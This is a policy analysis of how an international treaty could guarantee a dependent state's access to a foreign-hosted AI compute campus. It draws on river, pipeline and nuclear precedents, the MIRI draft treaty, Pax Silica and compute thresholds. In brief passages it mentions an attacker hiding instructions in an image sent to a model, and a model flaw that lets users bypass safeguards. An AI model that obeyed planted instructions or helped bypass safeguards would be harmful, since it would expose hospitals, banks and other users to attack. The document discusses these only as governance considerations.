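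Egypt still wants a binding agreement on how Ethiopia runs the dam. Its water minister, Hani Sewilam, said in October 2026 that Cairo had exhausted every path of negotiation, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt reveals what happened behind closed doors with GERD negotiations* (2026). Egypt and Ethiopia expelled each other's diplomats the same month. On 2 November, Sudan joined Egypt in calling their water security "indivisible", as allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026) reported. They relied on the 1959 agreement and asked for prior notice, consultation and consensus. Ethiopia also speaks of cooperation, but maintains that the dam is for power generation and development, and says it paid for the dam itself.

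Washington had offered in August to resume mediation, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Signals Readiness to Resume GERD Mediation As Nile Dispute Persists* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Cairo Insists on a Legal Settlement* (2026) reported that Egypt's foreign minister was still calling for a legal settlement and joint management in late November. There was no sign of new talks. Ethiopia has a full reservoir and working turbines, so a treaty could now only restrict how it uses them.

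Egypt's treatment of another dam suggests that it matters whether consultation comes before construction. Sewilam said in allAfrica's *Egypt Says It Backs South Sudan's Fula Dam After Review* that Egypt agreed to South Sudan's planned dam at Fula after reviewing the studies and taking part in consultations. This is Egypt's own account, and Egypt has an interest in showing that it opposes only projects launched without consultation. South Sudan's dams minister had also said that downstream objections would not deter his country. But Egypt consented before construction, when it could still ask for changes.

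### Less time to bargain over a campus

D would have far less time than Egypt had. The Ethiopian dam took 14 years from first works to inauguration, whereas xAI said that it built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. That is shorter than the six months the UN Watercourses Convention gives a notified state to reply to a neighbour's plans. A one-gigawatt campus would take longer to build, perhaps two years, but a 15-month timetable like the one set in 2015 would still use up most of that time.

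Unlike Egypt, D can choose whether to become dependent. Egyptians had farmed with Nile water for thousands of years before Ethiopia built anything, whereas D's hospitals will depend on the campus only after they have adopted its model and reorganised their work around it. Until then, D can refuse to sign contracts, and H may need its cooperation over the shared electricity grid, so D should ask for an access guarantee before its hospitals adopt the model. The United Arab Emirates did something similar as an investor. In February 2025 it signed a framework with France for a one-gigawatt data centre on French soil, with joint investment of up to $50 billion and "virtual data embassies", as Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes. But D may not have that much money to invest.

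O can also bargain for longer than any party to the Nile dispute, because H's campus will need new chips every few years and O licenses them. Ethiopia needed nobody's permission to run its dam once it was finished. The treaty could include two safeguards that the 2015 declaration lacked. It could require O to withhold the first chip licence until the rules on access and harm are in force, and it could set interim rules that apply automatically if the parties miss the deadline.

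### Six properties compared

The entries below for lifetimes and replacement times are rough orders of magnitude.

| Property | Dam on a shared river | Gas pipeline | Nuclear plant near a border | Frontier compute cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is control fixed by geography? | Yes | Largely, though new routes are possible | Yes | Only the host state's |
| Does one state's use leave less for another? | Yes, during filling, irrigation or drought | Yes | Only for its electricity | Yes for chips, no for copies of a model |
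| How fast can the dependent state find a substitute? | Years, if at all | At once from storage, otherwise months or years | The danger remains whatever it buys | Hours to months, if upstream states allow it |
| How long does the asset last? | A century or so | Decades | Decades | Chips about five years, models often less than two |
| Can outsiders observe its operation? | Water level and flow | Flow at the border | Radiation, but not conditions inside | Buildings and power use, but not the computation |
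| What is its military value? | Target and means of pressure | Target and means of pressure | Target, sometimes tied to weapons programmes | Runs models that armed forces can use |

Ethiopia will always be upstream of Egypt, but O's upstream position depends on a company and a supply chain. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that states can claim jurisdiction on several grounds under international law. Whether a claim gives a state real control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. If the company sold the campus in H to a firm from a fourth state, O would keep its control over chips but lose control of the operator, and the buyer's home state would become an upstream state. The drafter should therefore define upstream states by the powers they hold, so that the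 treaty still works after a sale.

River law also assumes that the river belongs to no single state. The Nile reached Egypt before anyone dammed it, but the model in D's hospitals exists because O's company trained it, so D cannot claim a share of the campus as Egypt claims a share of the Nile. A compute treaty could still give D a more modest protection by making existing reliance a factor when O decides whether, and how quickly, to cut a service. The 2015 declaration similarly lists "existing and potential uses" among the factors that determine a fair share.

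Rules for sharing a river in a drought could help when chips are scarce. At Colossus's ratio of 300 megawatts to 200,000 chips, a one-gigawatt campus would run about 670,000 chips, and a large training run could occupy most of them for weeks. A chip cannot process D's scans while it is training O's next model. The parties could reserve a fixed share of capacity for hospitals, much as states reserve a minimum flow in a river. But scarcity did not cause the order of 12 June. Americans lost the two models too, so nobody gained the computing that foreigners lost, and a formula for fair shares would not have prevented the cut-off.

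D could replace a model much faster than Egypt could replace the Nile. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that Anthropic's customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 in June. Washington lifted its restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A hospital could perhaps manage for that long with an older model or more radiologists.

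But the substitutes may depend on the same upstream state. Sobhan reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so a customer looking for a model of similar strength could have found that one closed too. The order to Anthropic was an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. O could just as easily send a letter to another company. More than 150 countries have no sovereign computing capacity, according to a UN report that the Mail & Guardian covered. Even if a substitute is available, a careful hospital will test it before using it on patients, which may take months. D therefore needs enough notice to switch and a substitute that O does not control.

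Egypt and Sudan still invoke a volume of water they agreed on 67 years ago, but chips and models soon become obsolete. A promise of 5,000 H100-equivalents, or of access to a named model, could be nearly worthless within five years. The parties could instead promise a function, such as reading scans to a stated accuracy, and regularly revise the technical figures in an annex.

Egypt can measure the river and watch the reservoir by satellite. Outsiders can also learn a good deal about a cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes AI chips as relatively specialised and physically large, which makes them easier to account for than data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites detectability as a reason to regulate compute. But a satellite image of the campus cannot show D what the chips are computing. D would notice a complete cut-off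 within minutes, but if the company gave foreign users a slightly weaker model, D's banks might take weeks to notice.

A cluster's military value makes O much less willing to accept limits than most upstream states on a river. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by being able to attack each other's critical AI infrastructure. If governments see clusters this way, O will want to keep the campus's workings secret and retain wide freedom to act. The UN Watercourses Convention lets a state withhold data vital to its defence or security. This exception covers a small part of what neighbours need to know about a river, but O could claim it for almost everything on the campus. River treaties therefore offer little help in drafting a narrow security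 exception.

The state that hosts a data centre can also lose from it, which is unusual for a dam. Ethiopia gets the electricity from its dam and Egypt bears the risk, whereas a data centre burdens its host's grid and water supply while many of its users live abroad. In Ireland, data centres took 21 per cent of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028, according to UNRIC's *UN Scientists*. H may reasonably ask D to pay for some of this burden, and the Columbia River Treaty between Canada and the United States is a precedent for paying an upstream state.

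### Gas pipelines and power links

Energy supply is a better comparison than a river for a loss of access. In January 2009, Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine for about two weeks, and Bulgaria and Slovakia had almost no other supply. As with O's order, a decision interrupted a service that people relied on. Singapore's imports of hydropower from Laos, which Just Security mentions, resemble a cluster with several upstream states, because the electricity crosses Thailand and Malaysia, and Laos or either transit country can interrupt it.

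D could also borrow a rule from the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which forbids a transit state, with narrow exceptions, to interrupt the flow of energy during a dispute until a conciliation procedure has ended. The rule protects buyers from the transit state but does not bind the exporter, so D would have to obtain the same promise from O.

After the 1973 oil crisis, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to hold emergency reserves and act together in a shortage. Just Security draws a different lesson from this history, calling for similar agreements on AI that guarantee access, and says that none exist yet. D cannot stockpile computing as it could oil, but it could keep a copy of a model and enough chips to run it if O licenses both. Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, also prefer the oil analogy to the more common nuclear one, but they are concerned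 with American access to chips rather than the position of dependent states.

The energy comparison fails where the product itself is dangerous. A gas exporter has no reason to fear that a foreign hospital will turn its gas into a weapon against third countries, but O may have good reason to fear that the hospital will do this with a model.

### Nuclear plants near borders

As a source of harm, the campus is more like a nuclear plant near a border than a dam. The neighbouring state does not control the plant, usually cannot veto it, and may suffer badly from an accident. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents just five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. A similar duty to notify would help protect D's payment network, since an early warning that someone had stolen a model's weights would give the banks time to strengthen their defences.

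The comparison has two limits. Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident, but no instrument in D can detect a theft of weights in H, so D would depend on the company's honesty or on inspection. Closing the campus would also contain the danger less than closing a damaged reactor does, because stolen weights can run anywhere.

Most of the literature compares AI to nuclear weapons rather than power plants. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and reports the common objections that AI is a general-purpose technology and hard to detect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) nevertheless treats the non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties, with their inspectors, as the strongest precedents for binding rules. A drafter can learn about verification from those treaties, but they are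 a poor model for access because a non-proliferation regime keeps a dangerous technology away from states that lack it. A club of technologically advanced states would exclude D, and Hatz notes that such a club may deepen the divide between its members and everyone else.

The energy and nuclear comparisons lead to opposite rules for an emergency. In a pipeline dispute, supply should continue while the parties argue, but at a nuclear plant, the operator should shut down the reactor before arguing. Both comparisons fit an order like that of 12 June, which cuts off a service on the stated ground of preventing a danger. If O issues such an order, D will ask for the pipeline rule and O will insist on the nuclear one. Unless the treaty specifies which rule applies and for how long, O will decide, because its order reaches the company first.

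## Choosing the parties, the facilities and the threshold

Whichever emergency rule a treaty adopts, it helps D only if O has signed the treaty and the treaty covers the campus. Before writing the duties in detail, the drafter must decide who joins, what legal form the text takes, how large a cluster must be to count, and which duties fall on H and which on O. These choices affect each other. A small group of states can agree on strict numerical limits but may exclude D. If the treaty is open to every state, D can join, but O might not.

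### Who has to sign

The narrowest option is an agreement between the United States and China, which would cover the operators of nearly all the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, build their draft treaty around the same two countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

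In the MIRI draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council, each with a veto. Other states join without a seat unless the council adds them. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two powers stopped, another country would catch up within a couple of years. All states therefore have to join. The paper predicts that the two powers would bring in nearly all the others through their influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

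D would get little from this arrangement. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing every training run above 10^22 FLOP. A university in D that rents chips in H could need Beijing's permission to train a model, under rules D has no vote on. If the agreement stayed bilateral, it would not bind H, which could still close the site or cut its power.

An open multilateral treaty would give D a vote. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares most of its wording and all its main limits with the MIRI draft but distributes power differently. Each party has one vote in a conference, and a council of 15 takes most decisions by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on the council, and the other ten members are elected by region. But if nearly every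 state joined, those without sovereign computing capacity would outnumber the rest by about four to one. O would expect them to outvote it on when it may switch off a model it considers dangerous. O could therefore stay out, and the treaty would then do nothing about an order like that of 12 June.

A coalition of suppliers and hosts needs only the states that hold upstream control, which for the campus are O and H. Both would be bound, and two governments can finish a text sooner than 190. D could still acquire rights under the treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties to a treaty give a right to a state that has not signed it, if they intend to and that state assents. If they meant the right to be irrevocable, they cannot later revoke it without that state's consent. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.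 However, D would get only what O and H chose to offer, and rival suppliers outside the coalition would owe D nothing.

All three options must account for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which most governments do not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a solution from the nuclear field. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

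### Pax Silica

A coalition of suppliers and hosts, Pax Silica, already exists. The American-led initiative aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding text in Washington on 12 December 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India had joined by 20 February 2026 (News India Times, *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration*, 2026). After a second summit in June, the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, by Bean's count (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*).

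In its one sentence on access, the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* states that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of technology behind the AI economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) read this as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had put India in a second tier of countries that could buy advanced chips only under licence. But a promise to endeavour does not oblige members to supply anything, and the declaration neither defines a trusted partner nor sets a procedure for ending access. It also supports cooperation to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access", so O could cite it to justify a cut-off as easily as D could cite it to object.

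The sentence did little to protect members from the order of 12 June, which shut out users in Britain, Japan, India and every other partner country. When The National (2026) asked how the order fitted with Pax Silica, a State Department representative replied that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

The second summit met less than two weeks after the order, while both models were still switched off. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 35 countries and regions signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* there. They again stated an intention, this one to "expand access to AI compute".

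India sought a firmer commitment. Its IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said India could not accept "abrupt cutoffs" in a technology it was expected to use (Financial Express, *Pax Silica Summit*). He told reporters that American officials had assured him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Hindustan Times, *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*). Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary who leads Pax Silica, did not repeat this in public and spoke of releasing the models gradually. Krishnan added that India would have to see how this worked in practice. The episode is evidence that a large dependent state wants an access guarantee and that American officials may be willing to voice one. But D could hardly enforce an assurance known only from one side's account of a meeting.

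The coalition's newest text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The ten countries that belonged to Pax Silica in February signed it, but the European Union and other later members did not. The signatories describe economic security as fundamental to national security and set out a shared understanding of which technologies and infrastructure need protection, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). VOA reports that they will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and that the declaration calls for coordinated action against economic coercion.

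The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but neither the introduction that Tulsa Today printed with the text nor VOA's account mentions any promise to keep members' access open. The US Commerce Department announced its chip-access rule on the same day. Singapore had just signed the declaration, yet it is one of the countries that the rule singles out, so membership evidently did not exempt it.

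China is not a member, and its foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing exclusive groupings in AI. The United States and China deal with each other separately, including through a planned channel for reporting AI incidents. Bean notes that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed group of its kind but warns that it will lose force unless partners see clear benefits. An access guarantee would be one such benefit. D could ask a member government to propose it in one of the five working groups planned in the San Francisco Declaration. These cover policy frameworks, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, safe harbours and security hubs, and the security of AI itself. None of their titles mentions access, so a member would have to put it on the agenda.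 Participants have discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

### Framework convention, full treaty or conditional treaty

A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves firm obligations to later protocols. This worked for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained few concrete duties, and the Montreal Protocol limited ozone-depleting chemicals two years later. It worked less well for the climate, where the United States ratified the framework convention of 1992 but never the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. O could join a compute framework, sit on its committees and stay out of the protocol on access. By the time D learned this, its hospitals might already rely on the campus. The Nile declaration of 2015 had the same defect, since it left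 the rules for filling the reservoir until later.

A full treaty puts every duty into one text, which each state accepts or rejects as a whole, unless the treaty permits reservations. This prevents O from picking only the parts it likes, but negotiations take longer. If the technical numbers are in the main text, states may also have to ratify every change to them.

In a conditional treaty, the parties accept duties that begin only when an agreed trigger occurs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes such a treaty with a compute threshold as the trigger. Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. O might accept this more readily than a ban, because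 the duties begin only when training reaches a scale that warrants oversight.

The parties can count operations, but they would find it much harder to agree that a model has become dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the wording of a test can considerably change a model's results, and that the UK's institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that a pass does not prove it is dangerous, since a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. If the trigger depended on such tests, O and D could argue for months over whether it had been met.

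Scher and colleagues raise a more basic objection to waiting, which is that a trigger based on capabilities may come too late because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. If it does come too late, governments would have to control the use of that model as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive measures.

This objection concerns dangerous training and is much weaker against a trigger for access. D's health ministry knows when its hospitals start using a model, and the company's records can confirm the date. An access guarantee could therefore start on that date without any test of what the model can do.

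A full treaty with technical annexes and a separate schedule for each large site seems best for the campus. The main text would contain the access guarantee and the division of duties, so that O could not accept the treaty's institutions without also accepting both. H, O and D would negotiate the schedule for their campus without reopening the treaty. Similarly, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country settles the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

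### The MIRI draft

The MIRI agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed draft so far. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Developers may carry out runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits only if they first submit their code and data for review and use methods on an approved list.

The rules on chips are just as strict. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Within 120 days after the treaty enters into force, each state must register these clusters with their locations, chip types and, where available, serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before chips move. The draft also restricts research into better AI methods, because these would let developers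 build more capable models without exceeding the limits.

By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because, they argue, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could kill everyone while a low one would sacrifice only some benefits. In their view, governments would not tolerate a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in any other industry. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until researchers can reliably control such systems, which might take decades.

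The paper concedes that governments lack the political will for the treaty, and proposes starting with transparency measures. It also accepts that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets during inspections. It raises the objection that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, and replies that a race to superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the technology. That reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is reasonably close, because for anyone else the harm from surveillance is certain and the benefit is speculative.

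Another objection is that a state that kept its chips could abandon the treaty and train a forbidden model before others could react. Scher and colleagues considered having the chips destroyed, which would give other states perhaps a decade's warning, but preferred to keep existing AI services running.

D would still have no secure access under the MIRI draft. The preamble mentions preserving the benefits of AI, but the articles on training and chips give no state a right to computing. Non-parties may not own or operate unsupervised chips that could lead to superintelligence, so D would have to join to keep even its own larger clusters. The limits on training would not prevent O from cutting off access to an existing model, so O could sign the draft and still send an order like that of 12 June. A drafter can still reuse the draft's definitions, its register and its procedure for changing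 the numerical limits.

### Four ways to measure a cluster

A drafter who wants to test a threshold on the campus first has to convert its electrical power into chips and operations. Assume that each H100-equivalent needs 1.4 kilowatts, about half for the chip and half for servers, networking and cooling:

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 700,000 H100-equivalents

This is close to the 670,000 that the ratio at Colossus gave. Assume also that each performs 10^15 operations per second, that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, and that one training run occupies the whole campus for 90 days (7.8 million seconds):

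700,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 2,000 times the MIRI limit. Scholefield and colleagues collected other thresholds from treaty proposals by Miotti and Wasil, Bilge, Trager and others, and the campaign group PauseAI. They added those in the European Union's AI Act, an executive order by President Biden, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. The table shows how soon a run on the whole campus would reach each threshold.

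| Threshold in FLOP | Where it appears | Time the campus needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 4 seconds |
| 10^22 | MIRI draft, for reporting and approval | 36 seconds |
| 10^23 | Bilge; MIRI draft, for post-training | 6 minutes |
| 10^24 | Trager and others; MIRI draft, for the ban | 1 hour |
| 10^25 | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10 hours |
| 10^26 | Biden order; SB 1047 | 4 days |

Every threshold in the table would cover a large training run on the campus, so the choice between them matters mainly for smaller developers, including D's university laboratories. On 16 H100s at 40 per cent of top speed, a laboratory would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues estimate about a week, which assumes the chips run at nearly full speed.

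FLOP suit a rule about training because they measure the training run itself, wherever it takes place. More training usually produces a more capable model, though Scholefield and colleagues note that this is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. But a limit on training FLOP does not cover inference, and D's hospitals and banks use the campus only for inference.

A facility is measured by its number of chips, expressed in H100-equivalents. Officials can compare this number with import and sales records before anyone trains a model. The MIRI draft defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It treats chips joined by a fast connection as one cluster, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading connected chips over several buildings.

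A low threshold is much harder to enforce than a high one. Scher and colleagues consider sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. Authorities would need to search sales records and question technicians to find clusters of 17. A compute treaty that is mainly about access and cross-border harm does not need to cover clusters that small. It could set a registration threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 14 megawatts, which the campus would exceed many times over and most universities would not reach.

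Electrical power is the easiest quantity for H to check, because the grid company already meters it. It also suits the duties on the shared grid and river, because a megawatt puts the same load on the grid and the same heat into the cooling water whatever the chips compute. But it is a poor measure of AI capacity, because an ordinary data centre that stores email can use as much power as an AI cluster.

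Dependence is the share of another state's essential use that runs on a cluster. Scholefield and colleagues discuss measures such as the amount of training data and a model's expected capabilities, which concern the model's danger and not dependence. For D, dependence matters more than the cluster's size. Suppose D's hospitals and banks together need 5,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.7 per cent of the campus and would use 7 megawatts. If the company moved their model to a small, separate building, that building would fall below the registration threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents. D would lose its protection while relying on the service as much as before.

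The access guarantee should therefore apply to the service wherever it runs. D might register a service that handles more than a quarter of the country's medical scans or card payments if D has no tested substitute that could take over within 60 days. These figures are illustrative, and the parties would have to negotiate the actual ones.

D can influence a threshold based on dependence. It could neglect to look for substitutes, or exaggerate how much it relies on the model, to strengthen its claim on O. To limit this, the treaty could require D to register a service before its hospitals came to rely on it, so that O and H could object, and to report each year on its efforts to maintain a substitute.

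The treaty can use all four measures, each for a different duty. It can use chip counts to decide which clusters must be registered, FLOP to decide which training runs must be reported, megawatts to set duties concerning the grid and river, and dependence to set duties concerning access.

### Keeping the numbers up to date

Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 3^5, or 243. A developer could then stay within the limit by using 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor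 of about seven on its own.

Scher and colleagues use this trend to justify their restrictions on research. To keep the same control over what people can train, their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would then be monitoring ordinary computers. A treaty that doesn't restrict research will gradually lose control over models of any given capability.

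Better chips distort the other measures. Suppose the work chips do per watt doubles every two years. After four years, the same power would support four times the computing, and if the company replaced all its chips, the campus would hold 2.8 million H100-equivalents without using more electricity. A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to 14 megawatts now, would then cover sites as small as 3.5 megawatts, so many more companies would have to register. A threshold of 100 megawatts would instead become looser, exempting sites with up to nearly 290,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 70,000 today.

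Proposals differ on how often to revise the thresholds. According to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil suggest a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would endanger security. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China can end it. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, a majority of the 15 council members is enough to keep the change.

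A veto is especially harmful when technology moves quickly, because a state that benefits from an outdated threshold can keep it by doing nothing. The annex could instead set a timetable in which, for example, the training threshold halves each year and the chip threshold rises at an agreed rate, unless the parties vote to change the schedule. O would then need allies to stop an adjustment. There is a precedent for such voting in the Montreal Protocol, under which a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. The change binds all parties without new ratification.

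D should ask for a different rule on changing the dependence threshold. If a simple majority could raise it from a quarter of medical scans to a half, other states could remove the protection from D's hospitals over D's objection. A change that removed a registered service from the guarantee should need D's consent or apply only to services registered later.

### Dividing the duties between H and O

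The MIRI draft requires each party to prevent forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction". On the campus, this duty falls on both H, which has jurisdiction over the site, and O, which has jurisdiction over the company. Both would be in breach if the company trained a forbidden model, but the training articles do not specify which of them should have checked. H could argue that it could not see what the software was doing, and O could argue that it had no inspectors in H.

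To prevent this, the treaty should list each state's tasks. H would issue the permit, keep the register of chips, supervise electricity and water use, and let inspectors in. O would make the company check its customers, keep records and protect the model's weights. O would also answer for any order to suspend a service. If O licensed the chips but a third state were home to the company, that state would take over the duties concerning the company, and O would answer only for its licences.

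Some tasks need both governments. H can make compliance with the treaty a condition of the company's permit, so that H can act if O neglects its supervision. O must promise not to bar the company from handing over records that the treaty requires. Otherwise the company might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

Even a careful list will miss something, and D should not have to work out which government was at fault before it can claim. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, when a rocket takes off from one state's territory on behalf of another, both count as launching states. The victim can claim the whole damage from either, and whichever pays can recover a share from the other. Under a similar clause, D could claim against either H or O for an attack on its payment network, and the two would divide the cost according to the campus schedule.

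H has good reason to resist such a clause, because it might have to pay for a failure in software it cannot inspect. Developing countries had a similar worry after Bhopal. The schedule could address this by requiring O to reimburse H in full when the failure lay in a task assigned to O. O might still refuse to pay, so H might also insist that the company deposit money or buy insurance before the campus opens.

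Selling the campus to a firm from a state outside the treaty could undo the arrangement, because nobody would have taken over O's duties. H's permit should therefore end if the campus is sold, unless the buyer's home state has already accepted those duties. This condition will be easier for H to write into the permit before construction than to impose once the campus is paying taxes and employing H's citizens.

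## Writing the duties on access, harm and notice

After dividing the tasks between H and O, the drafter has to word each one so that a tribunal could apply it. D wants continued service for its hospitals and banks, protection from harm, and early warning of new plans and accidents. The indented clauses are illustrations that no government has proposed, and their numbers are starting points for negotiation.

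### The access guarantee

> *Illustrative clause on access:* No upstream State shall interrupt or weaken a registered service in a dependent State, order an operator to do so, or refuse the chips needed to keep the service at its registered level, except as the following clauses allow.

A registered service is one that D has put on the treaty's list because its hospitals or banks rely on it. "Interrupt" covers an order like the one of 12 June, and "weaken" covers a company quietly giving foreign users a poorer model. The words on chips cover a licensing rule like the one from November.

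> *Illustrative clause on grounds for interruption:* An upstream State may interrupt a registered service only to stop a serious and imminent danger arising from the model, to exclude a user who has misused it, to deal with a physical emergency at the site or on its grid, or to carry out a binding decision of the UN Security Council.

The list leaves out trade disputes and foreign policy, so O could not lawfully stop the scans in D to win a tariff cut. If a bank employee in D uses the model to break into other banks, O can close that employee's account but must not interfere with the bank's fraud screening. A broad security exception elsewhere in the treaty could override the whole list, so the drafter has to write the exception and the list together.

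> *Illustrative clause on notice:* The upstream State shall give 60 days' written notice with reasons. If the danger leaves no time for this, it may act at once but shall give its reasons within 24 hours. Such an interruption shall end after 14 days unless the reviewing body extends it.

The sixty-day notice period matches the time that the dependence threshold allows for a tested substitute to take over. But notifying hospitals would also alert attackers, who would have two months to exploit a dangerous model before it went offline. O therefore needs an emergency exception to the notice period, though it will be tempted to call every cut-off an emergency.

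The 14-day limit makes that less attractive. In American federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side similarly expires after at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. The treaty should also bar O from issuing a second emergency order on the same facts, because otherwise O could renew the first one indefinitely.

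> *Illustrative clause on minimum service:* During an interruption, essential users shall keep the functions listed in the campus schedule wherever physically possible, either on the same model with restricted inputs or on an earlier model.

A model is often dangerous because of what users can ask it to do. A radiology program sends the model an image and receives a finding, so a doctor has nowhere to type a request for malicious code. O could keep that narrow connection open while closing the general service. An attacker might still hide instructions in an image, in which case O could insist on the earlier model.

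The same clause would bind H during a heatwave. Suppose the schedule reserves 2,000 of the 5,000 H100-equivalents that D's hospitals and banks normally use. Those 2,000 need 2.8 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each, so H could cut the campus's power by 99 per cent and still run them.

> *Illustrative clause on equal treatment:* An upstream State shall not restrict a service based on its users' nationality or location unless it shows that the restriction addresses the danger and that no neutral measure would do so.

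World Trade Organization law on services also has a rule against favouring nationals, but that rule protects foreign companies that sell in a member's market. D's hospitals are foreign customers who buy from O's company, so they need a separate rule. Equal treatment would also win D support inside O, because O's own hospitals and firms would object to a cut-off that also applied to them.

### The June directive under these clauses

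If these clauses had bound the United States on 12 June 2026, the access guarantee would probably not have applied to Fable 5. No hospital could have tested the model, adopted it and registered a service in the three days since its release. The guarantee is meant for a model that has been in use for a year.

If a hospital's service had somehow been on the list, Washington could still have used the emergency route, since the alleged flaw would have helped users find weaknesses in software. The hospital would have lost everything above its minimum service that evening. But Washington would have had to send its reasons to the other governments within 24 hours. In June, even Anthropic says it received no details. British or Japanese experts could then have checked Anthropic's claim that the flaw was narrow. Publishing the flaw would have taught attackers to use it, so the treaty should let a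 state share the technical part of its reasons in confidence.

Under a duty of equal treatment, the nationality restriction would have been hard to defend, because a method of bypassing safeguards works for users of any nationality. Washington would have had to restrict everybody or restrict only the dangerous function. Equal treatment alone would not have kept any hospital online that night, because Anthropic switched the models off for everybody. Its main effect would come later, by removing the reason to build citizenship checks that companies have when they expect foreigners-only orders. Once a company has those checks, it can easily carry out such an order without affecting O's own users.

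If the reviewers had refused an extension, the 14-day limit would have ended the interruption on 26 June, four days before Washington lifted its restrictions on 30 June.

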